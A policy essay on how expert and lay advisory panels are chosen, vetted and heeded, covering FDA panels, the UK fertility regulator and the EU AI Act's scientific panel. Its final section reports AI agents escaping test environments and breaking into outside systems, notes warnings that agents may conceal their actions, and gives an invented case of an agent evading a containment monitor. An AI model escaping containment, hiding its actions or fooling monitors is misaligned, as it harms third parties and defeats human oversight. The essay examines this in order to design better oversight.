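Critics of strict conflict rules say that companies pay specialists because they are leaders in their field. For a rare disease, the few doctors who have treated enough patients may all have worked on the sponsor's trial. A panel without them would be independent but might miss a side effect that any of them would have recognised.

Good evidence for this objection comes from a related field. A 2017 study by the economist Danielle Li examined scientists who review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Reviewers were more biased about projects close to their own work, but also better at telling which of those projects would succeed. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so seeking impartial reviewers could have made funding decisions worse.

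The balance may be different for drugs, because approving a bad drug and rejecting a good one do different amounts of harm. Suppose half the drugs a panel sees deserve approval. An impartial member reads the evidence correctly 70% of the time and votes accordingly. A specialist with a tie to the sponsor reads it correctly 80% of the time, but votes yes in a fifth of the cases where the evidence looks bad to them. The specialist votes correctly more often overall, 74% of the time against 70%, but supports 36% of the bad drugs, against 30% for the impartial member. If approving a dangerous drug is much worse than delaying a good one, the impartial member is the better voter despite knowing less.

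Regulators can avoid much of this trade-off by letting specialists with ties to the sponsor present evidence and answer questions in the open meeting, but leaving the vote to members without such ties. The panel would lose only the judgement that a specialist cannot put into words. The FDA already invites guest speakers, but this arrangement would work only if the public knew about the speakers' interests, and GAO found that the FDA does not explain how it checks those interests. Under this arrangement, the FDA would grant waivers only when a committee could not otherwise fill its voting seats. Kanter's results suggest that it should be most reluctant to grant them to people whose only tie is to the sponsor.

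Officials can use conflict-of-interest rules to select a panel for its views. In 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, barred scientists who held the agency's research grants from its advisory committees, saying the grants threatened their independence. Scientists who worked for industry could still serve. A federal court struck the policy down in 2020 because the agency had not justified it, and another let a similar challenge proceed. Kennedy's complaint about conflicts on the vaccine committee is similarly weak, since a 2025 study by Kanter and colleagues found that the share of its members who reported conflicts had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to about 5% in 2024.

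The Department of Justice now uses the earlier case to defend Kennedy. It argues that courts could review Pruitt's decision because he issued a written rule excluding a whole class of people, whereas Kennedy only made individual appointments. If the appeal court accepts this argument, an official who publishes a selection policy will be easier to sue than one who picks members privately. Congress could remove the incentive to pick members privately by requiring agencies to explain each appointment and dismissal in writing.

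Splitting the power to appoint, as the EU does for its medicines committee, would make it harder to stack a panel. It would not stop every kind of capture. Japan's nuclear regulators before 2011 depended on the power companies for their knowledge, and no disclosure form would have revealed that dependence.

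## Lay members, open meetings and public trust

Disclosure forms and balanced appointments don't help when every expert in a field shares the same mistaken assumption. So some regulators also involve lay people, who have no technical training or no professional stake in the decision. Most can speak but not vote, and a few have an advisory vote. At the UK's fertility regulator, lay people hold most of the binding votes.

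### Who may speak and who may vote

The FDA's drug panels usually have two lay seats. The patient representative is a patient or carer and needs no scientific background. According to the FDA, this person votes on committees that review drugs and biologic therapies, but not on medical device panels. The consumer representative speaks for the wider public. This person must be able to analyse scientific data and must work with a consumer or community organisation, according to the FDA's *Advisory Committee Membership Types*, so the seat rarely goes to an ordinary member of the public.

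The consumer seat can also be vacant, as it was on the cancer committee's roster in May 2025. *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests* (Sutter, 2024) reports complaints to the FDA that people with ties to universities, industry or patient groups often fill the seat.

Members of the public can ask to speak at a panel's open hearing. Neighbours of a planned reactor have a stronger right, because a licensing board must rule on any of their objections that it admits. They have to pay for their own lawyers and engineers, whereas Canada's nuclear regulator runs a fund to help the public take part in its reviews.

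Each French nuclear plant has a local information committee. Local elected officials hold at least half the seats, and the other members include environmental groups and trade unions. The committee can commission its own studies, request documents from the operator and the regulator, and question both at public meetings, but it has no vote on whether the plant may run.

British members of Parliament have no vote on interest rates either, but their questions can have consequences. In 2017 the Treasury Committee questioned Charlotte Hogg, a new deputy governor of the Bank of England, who had not told the Bank that her brother held a senior job at Barclays. Hogg resigned on the day the committee published a critical report. MPs did not need to know economics to judge a missing declaration. It is much harder to establish whether their questioning also changes votes on interest rates, since the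 Bank's rate-setters have many other reasons to change their minds.

| Route | Who takes part | Vote | What they can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug panel | Patient and consumer representatives | Advisory | Nothing |
| FDA open hearing | Anyone who registers to speak | None | Nothing |
| Contested reactor hearing | Neighbours, states, campaign groups | None | A ruling on each admitted objection |
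| French local information committee | Local officials, campaigners, unions | None | Documents |
| UK Treasury Committee | Members of Parliament | None | Answers in public |
| UK fertility regulator | Lay majority, with professionals | Deciding | The decision itself |

### How lay members vote, and who funds their groups

There is little evidence on how patient representatives vote. A 2015 report on voting and conflicts of interest on FDA committees, co-written by finance professor Joseph Golec, found that they voted for approval more often than other members, according to *Surprising Conflicts of Advisory Committee Speakers* (2016). There were too few patient representatives to say much about whether those with financial conflicts voted differently.

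Even a lay member who consistently leaned one way would seldom change the result. On a panel of 15, one member's vote is decisive only if the other 14 split 7–7. That would happen about 21% of the time if each of them independently had a 50% chance of voting yes, and about 6% of the time if each had a 70% chance. Close votes do occur, as with eteplirsen, and a lay member may also influence colleagues during the discussion, which a vote count cannot measure.

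Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined who funds the groups these members belong to. They identified 98 patient representatives and 39 consumer representatives from the records of 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022, then searched for the advocacy groups each person was active in during the year of the meeting and for those groups' donors. At 38% of meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that drug companies funded. At 11%, the funders included the company whose drug was under review.

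These figures are probably too low, because the researchers counted a group as having no drug-company donors if they could not find its donor list. Many of the ties were not disclosed at the meetings. The study did not test whether representatives with such ties voted differently. Companies fund most patient groups, so barring every group they fund would exclude many of the people who know most about living with a disease. Publishing each group's donors before the meeting would be a better first step.

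### Who speaks at open hearings

Leah Rand and colleagues read 1,481 testimonies in the records of 161 FDA meetings on drug approvals between 2015 and 2023. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory* reports that 82% of speakers supported approval, including 99% of patients and relatives with personal experience of the drug. The exception was public health advocates from groups not tied to one disease, 72% of whom opposed approval.

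At the FDA hearings, 43% of speakers disclosed a conflict of interest, and those speakers were 11% more likely than the others to support the drug. The FDA encourages speakers to disclose conflicts but doesn't require it. Many of the conflicts were modest. Rand said in the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?* (2025) that most conflicts among patients and families involved travel, since few patients can afford to fly to Maryland on a weekday unless the company pays.

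Paying for travel can bias a hearing even if every speaker is sincere. Suppose two thirds of the patients who took a drug thought it worthwhile, and a satisfied patient was 50 times as likely to speak as a dissatisfied one. About 99% of the patients who spoke would then support approval. Panel members cannot correct for this unless they know how the speakers came to be there. In *FDA Advisory Boards vote on approving new drugs*, panel member Suzanne Robotti told Shackelford-Nwanganga that members are not allowed to ask speakers about their financial ties to the company, a rule she called "insane".

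Rand's study was not designed to test whether testimony changes votes. 3D Communications' *Do Public Hearing Participants Influence Outcomes of FDA Advisory Committee Meetings?* tried to test this using 193 meetings on new drugs and devices from 2007 to 2014. Panels voted for approval at 79% of meetings where most speakers were in favour and at 50% of those where most were against, so the odds of a favourable vote were about 3.7 times higher when most speakers were in favour.

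The comparison does not separate the effect of the speakers from the quality of the product, because a drug that works well produces both grateful patients and favourable votes. The firm also has a commercial interest, and ends by urging companies to tell patient groups about the hearings. In its surveys, about four in five panel members said testimony could influence their vote in some way. Testimony probably has some effect, but nobody has measured how much.

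The FDA could survey everyone who took the drug in the trial, including those who dropped out, and present the results at the hearing. The panel would still hear vivid individual accounts, but it would also know how typical they were.

### A regulator with a lay majority

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses fertility clinics and embryo research in the UK. *Schedule 1 The Authority*, part of the 1990 act that created the HFEA, bars anyone from serving as chair or deputy chair who has ever been a registered doctor, worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or commissioned research that uses them. People with such backgrounds must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members. On an authority of 13, for example, four or five members would be professionals and eight or nine, including the chair and deputy chair, would be lay.

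The health secretary appoints all members of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) for terms of up to three years, and can remove a member only for long absence, unfitness or a disqualification such as bankruptcy. Decisions need a simple majority if members cannot reach consensus. HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) let the chair halt a vote if more professionals than lay members are present. Up to 11 outside experts advise the HFEA's scientific committee but cannot vote. Scientists cast most of the votes on the FDA's panels.

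The HFEA's best-known decision concerned mitochondrial donation, which replaces faulty DNA in the mitochondria, the structures that power a cell, with a donor's so that a mother does not pass on a serious disease. The child inherits a little DNA from a third person. The technique raised both a technical question, whether it was safe, and a question of values, whether anyone should be allowed to use it.

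The HFEA convened an expert panel in 2011, which reported four times over five years on safety and effectiveness. The HFEA also tested public opinion. Parliament then voted on whether to permit the technique, and the House of Commons approved it by 382 votes to 128 in February 2015. At a meeting in December 2016, the HFEA allowed clinics to use it in the limited circumstances the panel had recommended. Four members declared interests at that meeting, and two of them were legally responsible for licensed clinics, according to the HFEA's *Minutes of Authority meeting 15 December 2016* (2016).

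A committee of HFEA members must authorise mitochondrial donation for each named patient, which lets the regulator stop the treatment or tighten its conditions as evidence accumulates. Doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births in July 2025. Hawkes reports in *UK's approval of mitochondrial donation shows how decisions on gene editing* that Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, called the process a blueprint for later decisions on modifying the genome.

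Walport's praise is one official's opinion, and the outcome does not show what the lay majority contributed. The HFEA accepted its experts' advice, so a body made up entirely of scientists might have decided the same way. The chair is also "lay" only in the sense of coming from outside fertility medicine, and is hardly a typical member of the public. The Department of Health and Social Care asks applicants for a strong record of senior leadership in its information pack, *Chair of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* (2026).

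### The argument over lay decisions

Some critics of expert rule want the public or its elected officials to decide how much risk is acceptable. The political scientist Robert Dahl took this view even of nuclear weapons in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). Because facts and values are hard to separate, whoever makes the final decision about an embryo or a reactor will settle some questions of fact and some of value.

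The usual objection to lay decision-makers is that they cannot follow the evidence well enough. In interviews for *Analysing the landscape for prescription to non-prescription reclassification (switch) in Germany*, members of a committee that advises on which medicines pharmacies may sell without a prescription said they wanted to hear from patients but thought the scientific discussions too difficult for a patient representative. The HFEA partly addresses this problem by having lay members sit beside professionals and take expert advice. Workload is a more serious obstacle. Parliament cannot vote on every drug, and even the HFEA leaves many cases to small committees and staff.

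Other critics doubt that lay seats and hearings give the public any real power. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, classed consultation without any share of power as tokenism. One non-voting member of the German committee felt "not a real member", and some non-voting members missed most of its meetings. Organised interests can also take up places meant for the public, as the figures on speakers and funding suggest. An official can then cite an emotional hearing or a patient's vote as evidence of public support for a decision that a company wanted.

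These critics have the better case against the FDA's lay seats. One patient on a panel of 15 cannot speak for everyone who might take the drug, let alone for those who will pay for it through taxes or insurance. But they mostly criticize weak forms of participation, and they do not answer Dahl's point about who is entitled to decide. Someone who accepts both arguments would give lay people a deciding role, or leave the choice of acceptable risk to elected politicians, and would not expect much from a single seat. Ministers choose the HFEA's lay members, so even a lay majority does not remove the risk of a stacked panel.

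### Trust after officials overrule their advisers

Regulators often justify open meetings as a way to build trust. Daval and colleagues note that the FDA has cited favourable panel votes to support its decisions, for instance when it authorised COVID-19 vaccines for children. If a panel's support adds credibility, overruling the panel should presumably reduce it. No published study seems to have tested this directly.

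Existing surveys measure trust more broadly. *Trust in the Food and Drug Administration* (Feldman, Rand and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,021 people in the United States about their attitudes to the agency. RAPS's *Survey trust in FDA varies by group* reports the researchers' advice that the FDA should address concerns about its approval standards and about industry's role in controversial approvals. A one-time survey can show who distrusts the FDA, but not whether a particular decision caused the distrust.

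*Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* argues that the FDA, under pressure from well-meaning advocacy groups, gave too little weight to its panel, and that the episode threatens trust in dementia research. It cites a 2022 poll in which Americans' confidence in medical scientists had fallen, but the pandemic could easily explain that fall, so the poll is weak evidence that aducanumab reduced trust.

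Researchers could settle part of the question by giving two randomly chosen groups the same account of a real approval, telling only one group that the panel had voted against it, and comparing trust in the FDA. They would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference. A third group could read the FDA's reasons for disagreeing, which would test whether a duty to respond protects trust. Panel members interviewed for the Federation of American Scientists' *Policy Entrepreneurship for Regulation, Delivery, and Evaluation of Medical Products* complained that the FDA did not explain decisions that went against their votes.

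### What the public cannot see

Outsiders benefit from open meetings only if they can see the evidence. Daval and colleagues point out that FDA panel meetings can make public trial results that might otherwise stay private, so fewer meetings also mean less published evidence. But companies have a legitimate interest in keeping some of what they submit confidential. A rival could copy a manufacturing process that was made public, and a company that feared this might tell the regulator less.

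The HFEA holds its ordinary meetings in public, but may begin them with a private session on legal advice, commercially sensitive matters and anything else the chair reasonably wants to keep private. It posts recordings online, but the minutes normally leave out how each member voted. Researchers therefore cannot easily check whether lay members and professionals vote differently, which would be the most direct evidence on whether a lay majority matters. The Bank of England's interest-rate committee publishes every member's vote, and the HFEA could do the same without revealing any company's secrets.

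Conflicts of interest are also partly hidden. The FDA can authorise members to take part even when people might question their impartiality, and it does not publish these authorisations. Kanter and Mankowitz report that it issues them at 27% of meetings. Some may cover patient representatives whose groups take money from the sponsor, but outsiders cannot tell.

Confidentiality does the most damage when it covers safety evidence, as with the reactor design that American advisers could read but not discuss in public. Neighbours at such a meeting have to take the conclusion on trust, and a lay member who sees the full file cannot explain a vote to the people it affects. Regulators could require applicants to justify each redaction and publish a short description of what they withheld. Readers would at least know whether a missing page describes a manufacturing method or a failed test.

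## Who advises and who decides on frontier AI

Most governments do not require approval before a company releases a frontier AI model. The closest to an exception is China, where the internet regulator makes companies pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, though the assessment deals largely with political content. Elsewhere, the public bodies that employ AI experts test models, write reports or issue warnings, and the company decides whether to release its model. The European Union has given outside experts the most formal role so far.

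### Sixty experts and two powers

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). Developers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft, but they don't need a licence. Only the European Commission can enforce these duties, and it supervises developers through its AI Office.

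On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to advise the office (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The Commission says most of them work in universities and the rest in public bodies, independent research or civil society. The panel includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and its members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI risk, as chair.

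*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets the panel's rules. The Commission chooses members from an open call, with at most three from any country. They serve renewable two-year terms and may not work for a company that provides AI systems or models. The Commission may dismiss members who no longer meet the conditions on independence and confidentiality. The regulation mentions no power to dismiss someone for an unwelcome opinion, so members are more secure than the American vaccine advisers whom Kennedy replaced in a day, but the Commission can still decline to renew their terms.

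The AI Office also has considerable influence over the panel's work. It helps run the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission normally appoints the rapporteur and two contributors who carry out each task. But members may start preparing an alert on their own initiative, so the office cannot stop them from taking up a subject.

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue an alert, a formal warning about a particular model, if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the systemic-risk class. An alert requires a simple majority of all members, or 31 of 60. If only 45 members took part, 69% of them would have to vote in favour.

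The panel's other power is to ask the Commission to demand documents and information from a company. A rapporteur can make the request with the backing of at least a third of the members, or 20, and must show that the task is impossible without the material. The AI Office can refuse a request it finds unnecessary or disproportionate.

If the office agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors may read the documents, and only for a limited time. An alert based on those documents would need 31 votes, but perhaps only three of the voters would have seen the evidence. The other 28 would be relying on their colleagues' account, which is an acute case of the problem of shared evidence. Even a 50–10 vote might show little more than that three people had written a convincing summary.

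### What the AI Office owes the panel

The Commission does not have to consult the panel before acting on a model or deciding not to, so the EU has no mandatory referral like the one for American reactors. The one partial exception is that if the AI Office takes measures after an alert, the secretariat must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on them.

The duty to respond is uneven.

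| | Request for documents | Alert about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed, out of 60 | 20 | 31 |
| Deadline for the AI Office | Two weeks | Two weeks |
| If the office declines | It must give the panel its reasons | It closes the alert, with no stated duty to give reasons |
| What member states' representatives hear | Regular reports on requests and decisions | Notice before the office takes measures |

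The office must give the panel an explanation when it refuses a document, but apparently not when it sets aside a warning, supported by most of the panel's members, that a model is dangerous. The office's two-week deadline is much shorter than the 90 days American law allows for a written reply to the reactor committee or the accident investigators. But the two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the office can pause the deadline by asking for more information.

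Outsiders might not learn about an alert. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from trade secrets and information affecting the EU's strategic interests, but this requirement does not mention alerts by name. An alert probably counts as an opinion, since alerting the office is one of the panel's listed tasks. The EU courts require an authority to answer its scientific advisers with reasons of equal scientific quality. That rule might also cover alerts, but no court has applied it to one. A sentence in the regulation requiring the office to publish its reasons whenever it closes an alert would settle both points.

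The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model, and it may hire panel members to do the evaluation. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can then request that a company reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that does not comply. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission makes binding in place of further action. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this tool to EU competition law. A company that objects can go to the EU's courts.

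### The first months

These powers to enforce the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the maximum fine is 3% of a company's global turnover and that the responsible unit has 36 staff. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's engineers had slightly more staff.

The office immediately had a case. In July, OpenAI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached outsiders' real systems during similar tests.

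Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss the incidents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel then contributed questions to the requests, such as how often models had breached containment and what the companies had changed as a result.

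The panel does not seem to have issued an alert. The Commission's account of its work up to 25 November mentions none, and describes members still planning their first projects on cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. An alert would have added little to an investigation that the office had already opened, but it would have left a dated record of what most of the 60 experts thought. A list of questions included in the office's own letters does not provide that record.

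The investigation may also fail because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers the incidents, though Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the question as open. If the lawyers are right, the panel could warn about a model that escaped during testing, but the office could do nothing about the test.

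Critics want the office to go further. In an open letter, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argue that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

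### Bodies that advise and laws that require reports

The other public bodies have less power than the AI Office, and some have none.

| Body | What its experts do | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| EU Scientific Panel | Advise, with an advisory vote on alerts | A decision on each alert within two weeks |
| EU AI Office | Staff advise and the Commission decides | Documents, evaluations, restrictions and fines |
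| UK AI Security Institute | Test models and advise | Nothing |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test models and advise | Nothing under its voluntary agreements |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Advise the President | Nothing of its own |
| UN scientific panel | Advise governments | Nothing |
| California and New York laws | No expert vote | Safety plans, incident reports and fines |
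| Companies' safety committees | Advise or decide, inside one company | Changes or delays to that company's releases |

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the science ministry and employs its own technical staff, who test models that companies choose to share. The government said in its 2023 paper introducing the institute that the institute was not a regulator. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of the Commerce Department and does similar work under voluntary agreements. Both bodies see confidential evidence that no outside panel sees. But a company that disliked their findings could stop sharing its models, so they have reason to be tactful.

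President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, the Washington Examiner reported. A president can create such a task force without Congress but cannot give it licensing power unless a statute provides it. If all its members are federal officials, it is exempt from the Advisory Committee Act's rules on balance and open meetings.

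The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 experts and Bengio as co-chair. Its first brief assessed the Hugging Face incident. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief separates what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do. It neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as reassuring. This is good practice under deep uncertainty. The panel has no regulator to send its findings to, so no government has to reply.

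California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that bring it closer to California's law. The amended law requires incident reports within 72 hours and creates a new office in the state's financial regulator. Under both laws, the state mainly checks whether a company published a plan and followed it, and no expert panel judges whether a model is safe enough to release.

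### The companies' own committees

The people who decide work for the companies or sit on their boards. Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides. A safety committee of the board can review the decision and, according to the company, delay a release. Anthropic's policy in 2025 left the decision to the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer. Anthropic also set up a trust to choose a majority of its board, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company.

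OpenAI's process formally resembles the FDA's, with staff reviews, an advisory recommendation and one official who signs off. But at OpenAI that official runs the company that profits from the release. This is a greater degree of self-regulation than the FAA's reliance on Boeing engineers, who signed on behalf of a public agency and checked compliance with its rules.

The EU tries to improve these arrangements through its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must name who is responsible for overseeing risk, owning it, monitoring it and providing assurance that the controls work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these duties using practice from other safety-critical industries and adds a checklist. The duties could help an investigator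 find out who knew about a problem, but they don't give anyone outside the company a say in whether a model is released.

### Why the older models fit badly

Drug, reactor and aircraft regulators review products that stay much the same for years, so they can spend most of a year on each one. If a developer releases a new AI model every four months, a ten-month review would finish after two successors were ready. Developers also update models after release and connect them to new tools, so a finding about the version that experts tested may not apply to the version people use. After a company lets the public download a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), a recall order cannot retrieve the copies.

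Expertise in frontier AI is also unusually concentrated. Drug companies know their products better than the FDA does, but thousands of university doctors can interpret a drug trial. Only a few firms can train a frontier model, and they hold most of the records of how their models behave during training and internal use. Their staff often own shares. An engineer with $5 million in company stock would lose $250,000 if a delayed release cut the share price by 5%, more than most consultancy fees that would bar someone from an FDA panel. Excluding such people, as the EU does, makes a panel more independent but leaves it relying on documents that the companies wrote.

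No accepted test shows that a model is safe, whereas a drug company can compare its product with a placebo and an aircraft maker must meet a numerical limit on failures. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not put a number on the worst-case risk. Regulators are still working out who is competent to do the testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop on what qualifications and independence outside testers should have.

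Statistics alone will not fill the gap. To show with 95% confidence that an agent escapes its controls in fewer than one task in a million, a tester would need to run about three million tasks without an escape. That result would apply to ordinary use only if the agent behaved the same way there as in the test. A reactor does not change its behavior during an inspection, but the UN panel warns that current training can lead agents to conceal their actions. The panel also says that the incident reporting and independent scrutiny used in aviation and medicine may not be enough for AI agents.

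The harm in the Hugging Face incident happened during an internal test, before any decision on release, so a committee that met only to approve AI releases would have met too late. The FDA deals with this problem in drug regulation by controlling trials as well as sales. A company needs its clearance before giving an experimental drug to people.

### Licences, boards and verifiers

Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the companies admitted catastrophic risks but had "no convincing technical solutions", and called for governments to license frontier AI. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung, Miles Brundage and others, had already proposed safety standards, registration and possibly licences for the most capable models. Anderljung and Brundage now sit on the EU's panel. In September 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced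 a bill that would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that licensing would not work, because the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling, so the number of developers to police keeps rising. They also thought it would concentrate the industry and so make it more fragile. The first objection is weaker for frontier models, which few firms can afford to train, though models of the same ability eventually become cheap. The worry about regulatory capture is harder to answer. Large companies can afford a licence more easily than their rivals, and OpenAI's Sam Altman recommended a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023. There is also no accepted test for these models, so a licensing official would have to rely on judgement or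 on the applicant.

California nearly created an expert board with voting power. Senate Bill 1047 would have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons, and for industry and open-source developers. The board would have approved the rules on which models the law covered, but not individual releases. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Still, the design had merit, because new rules come up less often than new models, so a board has time to vote on them.

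Another Californian bill, SB 813, proposed private verifiers instead. The state would approve organisations to set standards and certify developers, and certification would give developers more protection against some lawsuits. Private verifiers could hire experts at market salaries and revise their tests quickly, but developers would choose and pay them, and might well pick the most lenient.

Most international proposals are for bodies that would monitor and advise. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway have led a call, backed by 20 other countries and the EU, for an organisation to monitor AI safety. The United States opposes international regulation. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and makes non-binding recommendations. A similar body for AI could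 pool evidence that national institutes now hold separately, but it would still depend on governments to act.

### Who would judge OpenAI's limits?

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

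Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A developer could game it by choosing the text or the version of the model, much as Chubu Electric chose its earthquake waves. An independent body would therefore have to keep the test text secret and run the measurement. This part of the job is technical, and a national testing institute could do it.

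Judging whether the safeguards are adequate is much harder, because "adequate" mixes fact and value, as "adequate protection" does in reactor law. The companies have the expertise to judge one another, but each would have a reason to hold back a rival, or to go easy on it in the hope of equal treatment. An agreement among competitors to delay products could also break competition law unless governments approved it. The British and American institutes have experts but no legal power to stop a release. The AI Office has legal power, but its evaluation unit has only 36 people, and the Office has no authority over a model that a company never offers in the EU.

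The proposal would be much stronger if the companies named a judge and agreed in advance to be bound by its findings. Governments could help them do so. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* that the Commission's president promised to bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace frontier AI development.

### An invented 6–3 split

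This example and its figures are invented. A company wants to release an agent that can run an office's computer systems by itself. The agent escaped its permitted area in 2 of 400 test runs, or 0.5%. The company has added monitoring software, which stopped 94 of 100 staged escapes. The company expects customers to start 100,000 runs a day, so the agent would escape about 500 times a day and the software would miss about 30 of those escapes. Because the escape rate is based on only two escapes, the true number missed each day could easily be anywhere from 4 to 110.

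A panel of nine experts votes 6–3 that the model is too dangerous to release. The six do not agree with one another.

| Members | Is the monitor as good as the test suggests? | Would 30 missed escapes a day be acceptable? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two | Yes | No | No |
| Four | No, it may miss half | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 5–4 | Yes, 7–2 | No, 6–3 |

Most members trust the monitor and most would accept 30 missed escapes a day, yet most oppose release. Political theorists call this kind of result a discursive dilemma. The four members who doubt the monitor expect about 250 missed escapes a day, because they think the agent can tell a staged escape from a real chance to escape. Separate votes on the size of a risk and on whether it is acceptable usually help an official, but here they support release while the overall vote opposes it.

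Suppose first that the vote is only advisory. The panel meets two weeks after the company applies, and the official in charge decides a week later. The record consists of the tally and the members' explanations of their votes. The official may approve the release without replying to the panel, or may cite the 5–4 and 7–2 votes as support. The members have little protection, since the official can choose others next time or hold no meeting. If the company wins approval, it has nothing to appeal. A customer who sues after an escape can point to the six dissenting votes, but the official could lawfully ignore them.

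Suppose the law requires the panel to report before anyone decides, and requires the official to answer in writing. The panel takes five weeks and the official four. The report has room to explain the disagreement between the four and the two. The official has to address whether the monitor works on real escapes, and the easiest honest way to do that is to test it. The release could start at 1,000 runs a day. After 30 days there should have been about 150 escapes, of which the monitor would have missed about 9 if the company is right and 75 if the doubters are. Counting them would require an independent check of the computer logs, and an escape could still do serious harm during the trial. If the official's reply ignores the doubters' argument, opponents can challenge it in court, as MetLife did when its regulators skipped a step.

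Finally, suppose the nine are a board whose vote is binding. The 6–3 vote blocks the release, so the company is entitled to a hearing and a reasoned decision, which together take six months. By then its next model is ready. The record, with findings, evidence and dissents, is the fullest of the three but also the easiest to attack, because the company's lawyers will ask how the board could refuse after finding the monitor reliable and the remaining risk acceptable. The board might avoid this by voting only on release and letting each member give reasons, though then the company would not know what to fix.

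A government also has the most reason to interfere with a board's members when the board makes the decision. Replacing two of the six opponents with supporters would turn a 6–3 vote against release into a 5–4 vote in favour. After the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, US board members who could block a product would probably have no protection from dismissal.

| | Advisory vote | Mandatory report and written reply | Deciding board |
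|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a decision | 3 weeks | 9 weeks | 6 months |
| Record | Tally and explanations | Report, reply and reasons | Findings, reasons and dissents |
| Likely result | Whatever the official prefers | Limited release with checks | Refusal |
| Removal risk | Official need not reappoint or consult members | Same powers, but a dismissal would follow a published report | Strongest motive to remove members |
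| Appeal | Against the official's decision, with the vote as evidence | Also against gaps in the reply | By the company, against the board's findings |

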